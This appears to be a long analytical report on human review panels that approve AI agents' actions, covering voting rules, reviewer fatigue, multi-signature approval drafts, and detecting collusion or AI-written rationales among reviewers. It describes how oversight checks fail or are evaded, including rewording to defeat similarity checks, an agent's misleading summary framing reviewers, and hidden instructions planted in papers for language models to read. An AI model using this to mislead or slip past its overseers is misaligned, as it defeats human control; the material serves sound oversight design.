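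Members should record their verdicts before they see anyone else's. Otherwise a junior reviewer who learns that a senior colleague has approved may simply agree, and the company will have paid for a second opinion that isn't independent. Members can discuss the case afterwards, as long as the software keeps the original verdicts.

### The decision rule

Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each catches 70 percent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 10 percent of safe ones. If any one of them can block an action, a harmful action gets through only when all three miss it. The probability of that is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, so the panel catches 97.3 percent of harmful actions. But a safe action gets through only when all three approve it, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9 percent, so the panel wrongly blocks 27.1 percent of safe actions.

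Under majority rule, the panel blocks an action if at least two of the three reviewers object. The probability of catching a harmful action is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 78.4 percent, and the probability of blocking a safe one, calculated the same way, is 2.8 percent. If all three must object, the panel catches only 34.3 percent of harmful actions, about half as many as one reviewer.

The last two columns of the table show what happens if, in half of the cases, all three follow a single verdict.

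| Rule | Harmful actions caught | Safe actions blocked | Caught if half the verdicts are copied | Blocked if half the verdicts are copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 10% | – | – |
| Any one of three may block | 97.3% | 27.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 2.8% | 74% | 6% |
| All three must block | 34.3% | 0.1% | 52% | 5% |

When any panel member may block, copying lowers the catch rate from 97.3 to 84 percent. A single reviewer already catches 70 percent, so copying removes about half of the extra protection that the panel gives. The log may look the same with or without copying, with three names beside each decision.

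Majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, but it misses eight times as many harmful actions as letting any member block. Which rule costs less depends on how many of the panel's cases are harmful. Suppose one of 200 invoices is fraudulent and, as before, a wrong approval costs 50 times as much as a wrong block. If any member may block, the panel wrongly holds about 54 genuine payments, and the total expected cost is equivalent to 55 wrong blocks. Under majority rule, it wrongly holds between five and six, and the total falls to about 16. The total for a single reviewer would be about 35.

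If one case in 20 is harmful, letting any member block a payment is cheaper than majority rule. With these costs, that becomes true once more than about one case in 40 is harmful. Letting any member block therefore suits a panel that sees only the most suspicious cases, while majority rule suits one that sees the general queue. A company can also make blocks less costly by holding and investigating a payment after a lone objection, instead of refusing it outright.

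Majority rule is a poor choice when members look at different things. If only one of three members checks the bank details, the other two can outvote the only person who could have noticed a changed account number. The weakness of letting any member block is that the panel becomes at least as strict as its most cautious member. The cautious reviewer in Turan's simulation considered only 45 of the 125 actions safe, so a panel with that member could have let at most 45 run.

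Two people can judge a case first, with a third joining only if they disagree, and the result is the same as a majority vote among all three. Our reviewers would disagree on 18 percent of safe actions and 42 percent of harmful ones, so a mostly safe queue would take about 2.2 reviews per case. Reviewing in stages saves less time if any member can block an action, because a safe case usually still needs all three reviews.

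### What panels take from the queue

Sending a case to a panel leaves each reviewer less time and attention for other cases. Turan's assumed fatigue formula shows how large that effect could be. Suppose three reviewers, each with a capacity of 25 cases, must review 100 cases. If they split the cases, each reads about 33 and tires only slightly by the end, and the team catches about 98 percent of harmful actions. If all three read all 100 cases in the same order, the team catches about 77 percent, even when any one reviewer can block an action. By case 65, each reviewer has only a one-in-five chance of catching a harmful action, so together they miss about half of the harmful actions from then on.

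That comparison is unfair to panels because it assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs. Suppose a fresh reviewer catches 70 percent and fatigue reduces this in the same proportion as before. Splitting the cases among the reviewers then catches about 68 percent, and having every reviewer read every case catches about 67 percent. The company has tripled the number of reviews without catching more, and it has held up more genuine payments.

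Much of the loss comes from the order of the cases. When all three reviewers read the same list in the same order, they are all exhausted by the last cases. If the software shuffles the list separately for each reviewer, a case near the end of one list will often be near the start of another. Under the same assumptions, shuffling raises the panel's catch rate from 77 to 91 percent if fresh reviewers are perfect, and from 67 to 77 percent if they catch 70 percent.

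A trial in British breast screening tested this idea, and its result doesn't support the assumption that readers tire within a batch. Two readers check each mammogram, working in batches. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) compared batches that the second reader saw in the same order as the first with batches in a different order, and found no significant difference in the number of cancers detected. NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time* reports that readers improved over about 40 mammograms, calling back fewer women without affecting the number of cancers found. If readers don't tire within a batch, changing its order can't help. Shuffling takes almost no effort, though, and may still help people who approve commands all day.

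A team can reduce the extra work by using panels only for the riskiest cases. Suppose the three reviewers, who each catch 70 percent when fresh, first judge the ten riskiest cases as a panel and then split the other 90, so that each reads 40 cases. If those ten cases contain half of all the harmful actions, the team catches about 81 percent, compared with 68 percent without panels, and does 120 reviews instead of 100. If the guard can't identify the risky cases, so that the ten contain only a tenth of the harmful actions, the team still catches about 68 percent, and the extra reviews bring no improvement.

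A company should also compare using a panel with giving one reviewer more time. In Lijo's model of checking, where finding a defect takes five minutes on average, three separate two-minute checks find about 70 percent of defects, the same as one six-minute check. The model assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the problem. A panel is better than a longer review only if its members have different knowledge or blind spots, or if one of them may be captured, since a captured reviewer may not object even after an hour.

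A panel is therefore worth the extra work in rare cases where a wrong approval would do serious and lasting damage, provided the guard can identify those cases and the reviewers have time.

### What happens when people check each other's work

No published trial seems to have tested panels of people who approve the actions of AI agents. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where two people often check the same dose or scan, and from laboratory studies of inspection.

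In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses checked only 36 of them, or 1 percent, independently. For 92.5 percent, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which researchers call a primed check. For example, the first nurse might ask, "That's five milligrams, isn't it?"

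Where double checks were compulsory, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but chance could easily explain that difference. Where checks were optional, nurses chose to double-check about a quarter of the doses, and the odds of an error in those were 29 percent lower. A nurse who asks for a second opinion may have a specific doubt and take the answer seriously. The nurses and doses may also have differed in other ways, because nobody assigned the checks at random. The study included only 36 compulsory independent checks, too few to learn much about whether independent checking works.

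Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two checkers and 2.98 with one. If those checks had also taken 6.4 minutes, preventing one error would have taken about 124 hours of checking. That could be worthwhile for a dangerous drug but not for a mild one. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered much to patients.

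Other studies leave the question open. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that let one nurse check drugs that two nurses had previously been required to check. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months a year earlier, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a systematic review found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates, partly because most studies had not defined independent checking or recorded whether nurses did it.

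People also skip much of a double check. In the simulated hospital room of *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the typical participant completed one of the seven steps before giving an opioid. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles, and warns that a completed form doesn't show that anyone checked independently.

A second checker can also make the first one less careful. When people share responsibility, each can assume that someone else will catch the problem, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The measurable result is social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone. In the experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a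 partner and expected only a team result made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even the partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance. They then checked about as well as people working alone, and the pair found more failures than one person did. This is a good reason for a review panel to record each member's verdict under their own name and tell them how they did, since members can easily put in less effort when the panel reports only its joint decision.

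Reviewers do not always loaf when they share a case, however. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which people searched noisy images for a rare letter, as a stand-in for reading mammograms. In one experiment, two people inspected the same images without seeing each other's marks, and they worked as hard as people who inspected alone. Solo inspectors found 40 percent of the targets and pairs found 71 percent, slightly more than expected from two independent inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over 320 images compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors.

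In the other experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner, but Cymek had scripted them to be correct for the first three-quarters of the images. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors spent 8.9. First inspectors knew that someone would see their marks, which may have made them more careful. Second inspectors were not significantly faster than people working alone, so the experiment is weak evidence of loafing.

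For the last quarter of the images, the scripted partner stopped marking targets. Pairs found about 67 percent of the targets in that part, and Cymek concludes that neither method was clearly better for the team. But this comparison favours shared verdicts, because the second inspectors had no marks to follow. On a real panel, later reviewers would see an earlier reviewer's mistaken approvals. Pairs also spent about twice as long in total on each image, so part of their advantage may have come from the extra time. The experiments did not test whether one person looking twice would have done as well.

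Cymek also reviews earlier studies in which sharing results did more harm. In a simulated chemical plant, where participants had three tasks at once, second checkers reduced their effort substantially when they could see the verdicts of a reliable partner. In a study of document checking, the second person spent less time and missed more errors when following a highly reliable colleague, but not when following a less reliable one. A panel that always begins with its best reviewer, and shows that reviewer's verdict to the others, may therefore gain little from the others. People who review agents often have other work to do, so the chemical plant study is probably a better guide to their behaviour than the letter search.

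Screening programmes show that double review can work. PSNet's *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) summarises an analysis of more than 800,000 mammograms in which using a second reader led to more cancers found and fewer women called back. Calling back every woman whom either reader flagged would have increased callbacks, so achieving both results must depend on how the programme settles disagreements. Cymek cites less encouraging studies of double reading, including one in which the additional false alarms outweighed the additional cancers found. Screening also gives both readers the same defined task and the same scan, conditions that many agent reviews lack.

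### Why agreement doesn't prove accuracy

When three reviewers approve a payment instead of one, how much more confident a manager should be depends on what the reviewers looked at. Suppose all three read only the agent's summary and approve every payment whose summary is reassuring. If 2 percent of those payments are fraudulent, the reviewers are wrong about 2 percent of them, and thirty reviewers who read the same summaries would be wrong just as often.

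Chang and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Agent Screening*. They consider any number of AI agents that judge items through a shared representation, meaning that the agents' outputs depend on the truth only through the same limited information. That information sets a floor on their error rate, however they combine their votes. The pattern of votes also looks the same whether the shared information points towards the right answer or away from it, so no analysis of the votes alone can tell a correct consensus from a wrong one. The theorem is about AI agents, but the reasoning applies equally to people who read the same summary.

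Chang and Zhang illustrate their results with an invented academic venue. Three AI reviewers screen 1,000 papers and nominate 200. Human experts read only those 200 and accept 120, so 60 percent of the nominated papers were acceptable. But any number of the 800 unread papers could also be acceptable, so the AI reviewers may have found all of the acceptable papers or as few as 13 percent.

A record of who nominated which paper narrows this range. Of the 120 accepted papers, each of the three AI reviewers nominated 30 that neither of the others did, each pair jointly nominated 6 that the third did not, and all three nominated the other 12. Among the papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first found 36 acceptable ones, and the second found 6 of those, or one in six. If the second also found one in six of the acceptable papers that the first missed, then the 30 that only the second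 found came from a total of 180, and nobody nominated the other 150. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many animals live in an area from how often they catch the same animal twice.

The true number is likely to be higher than 150, because reviewers tend to find the same easy papers, which increases their overlap and lowers the estimate. If so, the three AI reviewers found at most 44 percent of the acceptable papers. This assumption can fail if the reviewers specialise in different subjects. They would then overlap little even if they found every acceptable paper in their own fields, so the venue should apply the method to each field separately.

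Our company could use this method to count harmful actions instead of good papers. It would log every member's objections, investigate each action that at least one member flagged, and check how often members flagged the same harmful actions. If they rarely did, the panel is probably missing many more. The company should investigate lone objections even if it decides by majority, because recording only the majority's verdict would lose the information about overlap.

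Estimating the number of misses from agreement or overlap requires assumptions. To avoid them, someone has to examine cases the panel did not flag. In Chang and Zhang's example, experts who read a random sample of 192 of the 800 rejected papers could estimate the number of good papers missed to within 50, with 95 percent confidence. A fourth AI reviewer similar to the other three would find at most 30 more acceptable papers. The audit would use nearly all of a budget of 200 expert reviews, while adding the fourth reviewer might require far fewer. The fourth reviewer could therefore be a better use of money for a venue that mainly wants to find good papers, although the venue would not learn how many it was still missing.

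### Approvals that need several signatures

Two drafts from July 2026 describe how software could enforce a panel's decision. Like Sato's, they are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards, and they expire in January 2027 unless renewed. Each author works for an organisation associated with the protocol.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to transfer $2.4 million. The company's policy requires two approvers, who have 15 minutes to respond. Each sees the details of the transfer and signs them with a cryptographic key stored on a personal device, using a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The signature covers only this exact transfer. The initiator can't be an approver, the approvers must be two different people, and both must sign before the transfer is authorised. In the strictest version, the payment system itself verifies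 the signatures before it releases the money.

*counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026) proposes a similar scheme. The agent signs a request that names the permitted approvers, the number of approvals needed, the deadline and what happens if nobody answers. In one example, a company's chief marketing officer and its brand lead must both approve a social media post, and the software rejects the post if they don't respond within 15 minutes. Kumaresan is mainly concerned about a dishonest coordinating service, which can delay a request but can't forge the approvers' consent because it doesn't hold their keys.

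The number of signatures such a policy requires is also a decision rule. If two people receive a request and both must sign, either can block it. If two signatures out of three are enough, blocking it takes two refusals, which is majority rule. A larger pool can stop fewer harmful actions than a single reviewer would. Suppose five people may approve, any two signatures are enough, and a refusal counts only as a missing signature. If each person independently catches 70 percent of harmful actions, the group stops about 53 percent. An agent's owner could also keep asking until two people agreed. Schrock limits this by making a signed refusal as final as an approval, but a doubtful reviewer who doesn't answer still doesn't block the action. Naming the two approvers in advance would remove the problem.

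Valid signatures prove that certain keys signed a certain action. In Kumaresan's example, the brand lead signs 95 seconds after the chief marketing officer, who in many companies would be the brand lead's boss. The signatures would be equally valid whether the brand lead studied the post or merely saw that the boss had approved it. If a company used two signed receipts to document the AI Act's two-person check, they also wouldn't show whether the second person had examined the case or just followed the first.

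Schrock tries to stop a dishonest service from giving approvers different accounts of the same action. If the agent gives a reason for its request, every approver must see the same wording, labeled as an unverified claim. The rule makes deception easier to detect, but it exposes every approver to the same framing. A company could keep the rule and still have each approver consult a different source before reading the agent's reason.

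Schrock also warns that approvers will rubber-stamp requests if there are too many, and reserves signatures for rare, high-risk actions. Schrock acknowledges that requiring distinct approvers doesn't stop one person who controls several registered identities, an approver acting under coercion, or several approvers who collude. The receipts would at least show whose keys were used to approve the action.

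## Collusion between reviewers and similarity checks

Two valid signatures on a payment can come from two people who agreed in advance to sign. Schrock's draft doesn't solve this problem, and software that only counts approvals can't detect it. A company has to look for traces of the agreement, which depend on the form the agreement takes.

### Three forms of collusion

In the mildest form of collusion, reviewers copy or defer to a colleague's verdict, often without discussing it. Their reviews then tend to have similar wording, the same mistakes and verdicts recorded seconds apart.

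Reviewers who also own agents can trade approvals. Suppose Ana runs the invoice agent and reviews Ben's refund agent, while Ben reviews hers. If each approves the other's cases, both agents look productive. The sign of such a trade is that each approves more of the other's cases than their colleagues would.

A reviewer can also cooperate with the person whose agent is under review, in return for money or a favour, or because of a threat. Comparisons with colleagues may show that the reviewer is unusually lenient towards one department, but capture produces the same pattern without any agreement. Proof of collusion usually has to come from messages, payments or a witness.

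No published study seems to document any of these forms of collusion among people who review AI agents. Idowu and colleagues describe collusion between the agents themselves, such as pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether a reviewer disagrees with an agent less often over time, but they treat a decline as a sign of growing acquiescence rather than coordination.

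The evidence on collusion among people comes from academic peer review, paid data work and business cartels. According to Idowu and colleagues, collusion is easiest when a small group meets repeatedly, members can observe one another and punish anyone who breaks the agreement, outsiders can't easily join, and nobody outside is watching closely. A four-person review team whose members can all read one another's verdicts meets several of these conditions. Reviewers usually have less to gain than cartel members, but saving an hour of reading a day may be enough of an incentive.

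### Collusion rings in computer science

Large computer science conferences resemble a company whose agent owners also serve as reviewers, because many people who submit papers also review other people's. Reviewers can usually "bid" for the papers they want to review, and colluders can bid for one another's. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* reports that three conferences held in 2019 found evidence of such collusion. After the computer scientist Michael Littman wrote about the problem, many more researchers contacted him with similar accounts.

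One well-documented case involved the 2019 International Symposium on Computer Architecture. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and its partner IEEE received allegations in June 2019. ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021) reports that two early inquiries, one of which interviewed reviewers, found no tangible evidence.

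In January 2020, a witness emerged whom nobody had interviewed, and an anonymous blogger published confidential details of the reviews. A new investigation then spent more than 800 hours on emails, social media posts, interviews and forensic analysis of several devices. It found that several people had repeatedly shared reviewers' names and scores. They had also asked others to draft messages supporting a submission, to be posted in the review system. The announcement mentions no statistical test. The case progressed after someone with inside information made it public, and a company relying only on software to find collusion might have missed it.

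Researchers have since tried to detect collusion rings automatically. They lack records of how real colluders behave, so they insert invented rings into realistic data. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) tested established algorithms that look for groups who bid unusually heavily on one another's papers. Every algorithm missed some rings that were larger than any comparably dense group of honest reviewers. According to the study, bids and authorship alone are not enough to detect rings effectively.

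*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) reports similarly poor results for four families of detectors. Colluders who chose partners working on related topics were especially hard to find, because their bids looked normal. *CABAL* (2026) simulated collusion in a pool of 140 reviewers and also found that detectors often confused it with shared expertise. Stricter filtering of the bids made colluders easier to locate but recovered only a small subset of them.

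*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) looks for anomalies in outcomes instead of bids and reports good results even when several rings operate at once. These rings were also artificial, and the method assumes that colluders share an identifiable academic background. None of these results shows how well a detector would find real colluders.

A company would have the same trouble telling collusion from expertise. Two database specialists may review each other's agents because nobody else understands those agents. In a record of who reviewed whom, they would look the same as two people trading favours.

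### Copied answers in paid rating work

Unlike peer review, paid data work has produced a set of confessions to collusion. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) studied 123 people whom an online retailer had asked to rate products from 1 to 10. Thirty-six admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to 11 people. According to the paper, one person in such a group does the rating and the others copy it with small changes to avoid detection. The colluders want to be paid without doing the work and don't care which products score well.

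The detection method first subtracts each product's average rating, so that two people don't look similar just because they both rate a popular product highly. It then uses cosine similarity to compare the remaining pattern of high and low ratings for each pair of people. This measure is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. The method flags any pair above 0.85. It classified 93.5 percent of the raters correctly and found about 95 percent of the colluders.

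About 14 percent of the people the method flagged had not admitted to colluding, though KhudaBukhsh and colleagues suggest that some of them may have colluded and kept quiet. Innocent people would make up a much larger share of those flagged in a workforce where collusion is rare. The published rates imply that the method flagged about 7 percent of the people classed as honest. If 20 of 1,000 reviewers colluded, it would flag about 19 of them and about 69 honest people, so nearly four in five of those flagged would be innocent.

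Although nobody intended to distort the results, the copying shifted the average rating by more than 5 percent for at least half of the products, and by nearly 18 percent in one case. Treating each detected group as a single rater removed most of the distortion. A company could do the same with a panel by counting two matching verdicts as one until someone has checked them.

The method suits opinions better than questions with right answers, as the researchers warn, because two people who both answer correctly will match perfectly. Many decisions about whether to approve an agent's actions have a right answer, so a company can't simply apply the 0.85 threshold to its reviewers' verdicts.

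### Comparing written reasons

Reviewers' written reasons vary more than their verdicts, so copied reasons are easier to spot. The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol already stores a written reason with each human edit. The check described here combines standard ways of comparing texts, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on reviewers of AI agents.

The company first collects each rationale with its case, reviewer, verdict and time. It should also record whether the reviewer could see a colleague's rationale before writing. If so, similar wording may result from the design of the review screen rather than collusion.

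The software then removes text that the reviewer didn't write, such as form headings, menu options and passages pasted from the agent's summary. Otherwise, two rationales that share the same 40 words of form text and each add 15 words by the reviewer will look alike whatever the reviewers wrote. The software should also replace supplier names and amounts with neutral markers.

One way to compare what remains is to count shared word sequences. Take these two invented rationales:

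- "Supplier is in the register and the delivery note matches the order"
- "Supplier is in the register and the signed note matches the order"

The two texts each contain ten overlapping three-word sequences. They share seven of these, because changing one word altered the other three. Together they contain 13 different sequences, so their similarity is 7/13, or 0.54. A reviewer could avoid the check by writing "The firm appears on the official list and its paperwork agrees with what we bought", which shares no three-word sequence with either text.

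Text embeddings can catch such rewording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, which the software can compare with cosine similarity. But two honest reviewers who checked the same register and delivery note will also write sentences with similar meanings. Shared word sequences are therefore better evidence of copying, while embeddings are more useful for finding cases to examine more closely.

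To set a threshold, the company needs a baseline of rationales that it knows people wrote independently. It could have reviewers in different offices judge a set of old cases without contacting one another, then choose a similarity level that only one pair of rationales in 1,000 exceeds. The baseline must cover the same kinds of case as the queue, because rationales for routine refunds will resemble one another more than rationales for changes to an agent's permissions.

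Finally, the software sends the matches to a person, who sees both texts, the cases and the times. Even a low false-match rate can make this step impractical. Comparing 2,000 rationales with one another produces about 2 million pairs (2,000 × 1,999 / 2), so a false-match rate of 0.1 percent would flag about 2,000 pairs by mistake. Checking these at five minutes each would take about 167 hours, which would overload the person checking and make a handful of genuine matches easy to miss.

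The company can avoid most of this work by comparing fewer pairs. If the 2,000 rationales come from 1,000 cases with two reviewers each, it could compare only the two rationales for each case, which makes 1,000 pairs. Honest rationales will match more often when they describe the same facts, so the threshold should be based on honest pairs from the same case. Even with a false-match rate of 2 percent, the company would have only about 20 false matches to check.

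Another approach is to look for pairs of reviewers whose rationales match repeatedly. If two reviewers wrote 100 rationales each, there are 10,000 pairs of rationales to compare. At a false-match rate of one in 1,000, about ten false matches are normal, and 60 would stand out. However, the matches aren't independent. If both reviewers used the same favourite sentence ten times, that sentence produces 100 matches, and the person checking should count it once.

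Rare shared mistakes deserve more weight than a high similarity score. If two reviewers write that they checked a delivery note dated 31 June, one probably copied the other, or both copied the agent.

### Comparing verdicts and shared misses

Agreement between verdicts is much weaker evidence of collusion. If two independent reviewers each reject 5 percent of cases, they both approve 90.25 percent (0.95²) and both reject 0.25 percent (0.05²), so they agree on 90.5 percent without any contact.

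Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, offer a model that shows how little copying adds. Let *a* be the share of cases on which two people would agree if they worked independently, and *h* the share on which they collude. The expected agreement is

*h* + (1 − *h*)*a*.

If two reviewers copied each other's verdicts on half of all cases (*h* = 0.5), their agreement would rise from *a* = 0.905 to 0.9525, an increase of less than five percentage points.

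Song's method estimates *a* from each worker's apparent accuracy, because two experts who always answer correctly will always agree. It performed well in many simulations of ten workers, but it needed plenty of shared tasks and a realistic model of how independent workers behave. It failed when half of the workers always colluded and always gave the wrong answer, because it could not distinguish the honest half from the colluding half.

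Shared errors are more informative than shared correct decisions, because two careful reviewers have less reason to make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers see the same 200 harmful test cases and each misses 20, or 10 percent. If their misses are independent, the expected number of shared misses is 200 × 0.1 × 0.1, or two. Twelve shared misses would call for an inquiry, since the probability of at least that many under independence is about two in a billion.

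That tiny probability applies only if every test case is equally hard. Suppose 20 of the 200 cases are difficult, and each reviewer independently misses 70 percent of those and about 3 percent of the rest. Each still misses about 20 in total, but they would now be expected to share ten misses, so sharing twelve would be unremarkable. The company can check this by looking at other pairs of reviewers. If most pairs share about ten misses, the cases are hard, but if most share two or three, something links these two reviewers.

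A company that checks many pairs of reviewers also needs a high threshold. Twenty reviewers form 190 pairs. If each reviewer missed 20 equally difficult cases, one or two pairs would probably share six or more misses by chance.

These tests are of little use against a reviewer who secretly helps an agent's owner, because that reviewer's mistakes may not resemble any colleague's. Comparing the reviewer's rationales with the owner's messages might help, since colluders in the computer architecture case asked other people to draft text for them. But such a search intrudes on private communication and should require a specific reason.

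### Innocent explanations

Reviewers can produce nearly identical rationales without contacting each other. Many organisations teach standard wording, and a reviewer who writes "three-way match confirmed" after checking an invoice against its order and delivery note is following instructions. Adding approved phrases to the list of text the software removes will get rid of many of these matches.

Reviewers who took the same training can share mistakes as well as wording. If a course never mentioned that fraudsters often change a supplier's bank details shortly before a payment, everyone who took it may miss the same cases. Comparing them with reviewers who trained elsewhere would show this, and the remedy is to improve the course.

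A misleading summary can have the same effect. If the agent describes a new supplier as an existing one, several honest reviewers may repeat the claim and approve the payment. The test for capture by the agent's framing, in which some reviewers see only the documents, would also reveal this. Reviewers who rely on a summary instead of opening the documents may be doing a poor job, but they haven't colluded.

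### When an AI model writes the reasons

Reviewers who use the same AI model to write their reasons may also sound alike. Some will have judged the case themselves and used the model only for wording, while others will have given it the case and pasted in its answer. A similarity check can't distinguish between these uses, although the panel loses an independent judgment only in the second case.

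Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, offers a model of why people might hand over the judgment too. It concerns reviewers for academic journals, who can decline an invitation, do the work or submit an AI-written report without evaluating the paper. Accepting has a basic payoff *R*, which is negative because it brings deadlines and administration. A report that looks competent earns a reward *ψ*. Doing the work costs *c*, which is lower for more conscientious people, and an AI-written report earns only a fraction *γ* of the reward. The payoffs are:

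| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Do the work | *R* + *ψ* − *c* |
| Submit an AI-written report | *R* + *ψγ* |
| Decline | 0 |

Submitting an AI-written report becomes worthwhile once *γ* reaches −*R*/*ψ*. As an invented example, let *R* be −2 and *ψ* be 5, with *c* spread evenly from 0 to 6. While AI is weak, people accept only if the work costs them less than 3, so half accept, and all of those do the work. When *γ* reaches 0.4, an AI-written report breaks even, so in the model everyone accepts but still only half do the work. At first, the extra reports come entirely from people who used to decline. As AI improves further, some people who used to do the work stop, and when *γ* is 0.8, only one in six people still does it.

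Employees usually can't decline their cases, which changes the prediction. With the same values but no option to decline, the share who do the work falls gradually, from 83 percent when AI is useless to 50 percent at 0.4 and 17 percent at 0.8. A company might therefore see no sudden change to alert it.

Hakobyan also models detection as a screen that removes some AI-written reports after reviewers submit them. If half of 100 reports are real and the screen catches 80 percent of the others, 60 reports remain and 50 of them are real. In the main version of the model, reviewers don't anticipate the screen, so it filters reports without deterring anyone.

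The model is theoretical and includes no data. It also treats each AI-written report as random noise unrelated to the other reports, which probably understates the danger to a panel. If three reviewers give the same misleading summary to the same AI model, they may all receive the same wrong answer.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that some reviewers use AI even after agreeing not to. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in each submitted paper that only a language model would normally read. The instructions told the model to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The organisers found 795 reviews that broke the rule, about 1 percent of all reviews, by 506 people. The method mainly catches people who paste in a model's output unchanged, so the true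 number may be higher.

This is a more reliable signal than an impression that a text sounds like AI. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review by someone under the ban at 0.0001. But a company should be cautious about copying the method. Attackers also use hidden instructions to manipulate AI agents, and a hidden instruction in an invoice file could confuse other software that reads it.

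Researchers who pay people for written answers face the same problem with weaker tools. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 surveyed researchers said they had seen AI-written responses. Of those 44, 38.6 percent had rejected submissions and the same share had blocked workers. According to the paper, the signals used to identify AI writing are often subjective or impossible to verify, so some of those workers may have lost pay unfairly.

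ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, took a milder approach in 2026. It ran two AI-text detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and flagged a review to the senior reviewers in charge of the paper only if both detectors classified it as entirely AI-generated. The senior reviewers then treated the flag as one factor in judging the review's quality. The organisers did not want to punish reviewers whose judgments were sound but who had used AI to help with the writing.

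A company could follow the same principle by asking a flagged reviewer to open a recent case and point to the evidence that decided it. A reviewer who made the judgment should usually be able to do this, even if they didn't write the sentence themselves. The company could also accept rough notes, which would remove one reason to use AI.

### Making collusion harder

Hiding reviewers' identities from one another makes it harder for them to copy or bargain. Anonymity also protects reviewers from the people they judge. In November 2025, someone exploited a software bug to collect and circulate the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers at the ICLR conference, 45 percent of the total. ICLR learned of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that outsiders had threatened reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers froze discussion, restored earlier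 scores and put a new person in charge of each paper. The incident shows how quickly people may try to use the names once they have them, though not how much collusion anonymity normally prevents.

In a small company with four reviewers, they can't be anonymous to one another, because they will recognise each other's writing and know who is on shift. They can still record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, and the agent's owner can learn the outcome without learning who decided it. The log should keep the reviewers' names so that an auditor can see them.

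Hidden verdicts may also weaken an existing agreement. Idowu and colleagues explain that regulators often prefer sealed bids in auctions because a cartel member can break a deal without the others noticing at once. Similarly, a reviewer who has promised to approve a colleague's case can quietly reject it if the verdicts stay secret. But reviewers then learn less from one another, so a company might keep individual verdicts secret only for its riskiest cases.

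Pairing reviewers at random makes it harder for any two people to count on being assigned the same case. Four reviewers can form six pairs, so any two of them share one case in six on average. With ten reviewers, they share one in 45. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a more selective method, which uses past joint work to estimate the probability that workers are colluding and recommends teams of people who probably aren't.

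Random pairing can still assign two agent owners to review each other's agents. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies assignments that avoid review cycles, in which each person reviews the next person's work and the last reviews the first's. For Ana and Ben, barring one of them from reviewing the other's agent is enough. Longer cycles are harder to avoid. If every owner's agent is reviewed by another owner, following the chain from owner to reviewer must eventually lead back to someone already on it. The company can remove all cycles only by giving some of the work to reviewers who own no agents.

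Declarations of interest help decide who should not review a case. A useful form would ask about reporting lines, shared bonuses, close friendships and recent work on the agent. *Best Practices for Conference Reviewing* (2021), from ACM SIGARCH and IEEE TCCA, tells authors to list all legitimate conflicts and no others, and specifies that asking someone for feedback on a draft does not create a conflict. Without the limit to legitimate conflicts, an agent's owner could claim a conflict with every strict reviewer.

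A declaration relies on honesty, but it can make collusion easier to prove later. Idowu and colleagues make this point about certificates in which bidders state that they haven't consulted competitors. A confidential way to report collusion may help more, given how the computer architecture case came to light. Competition authorities also offer immunity to the first cartel member who confesses, which is how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. A company could promise lighter treatment to a reviewer who reports an arrangement early, though it would have to guard against false accusations.

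### Handling a flagged reviewer

When a pair of reviewers is flagged, the company should examine their cases before it investigates either person. It can have someone else re-examine the riskiest approvals and stop pairing the two reviewers for a while, without accusing either of them. After the same software leak, ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* said that, on nine papers, the organisers had replaced senior reviewers whose names were exposed. It said they did this as a precaution and had no evidence against the authors.

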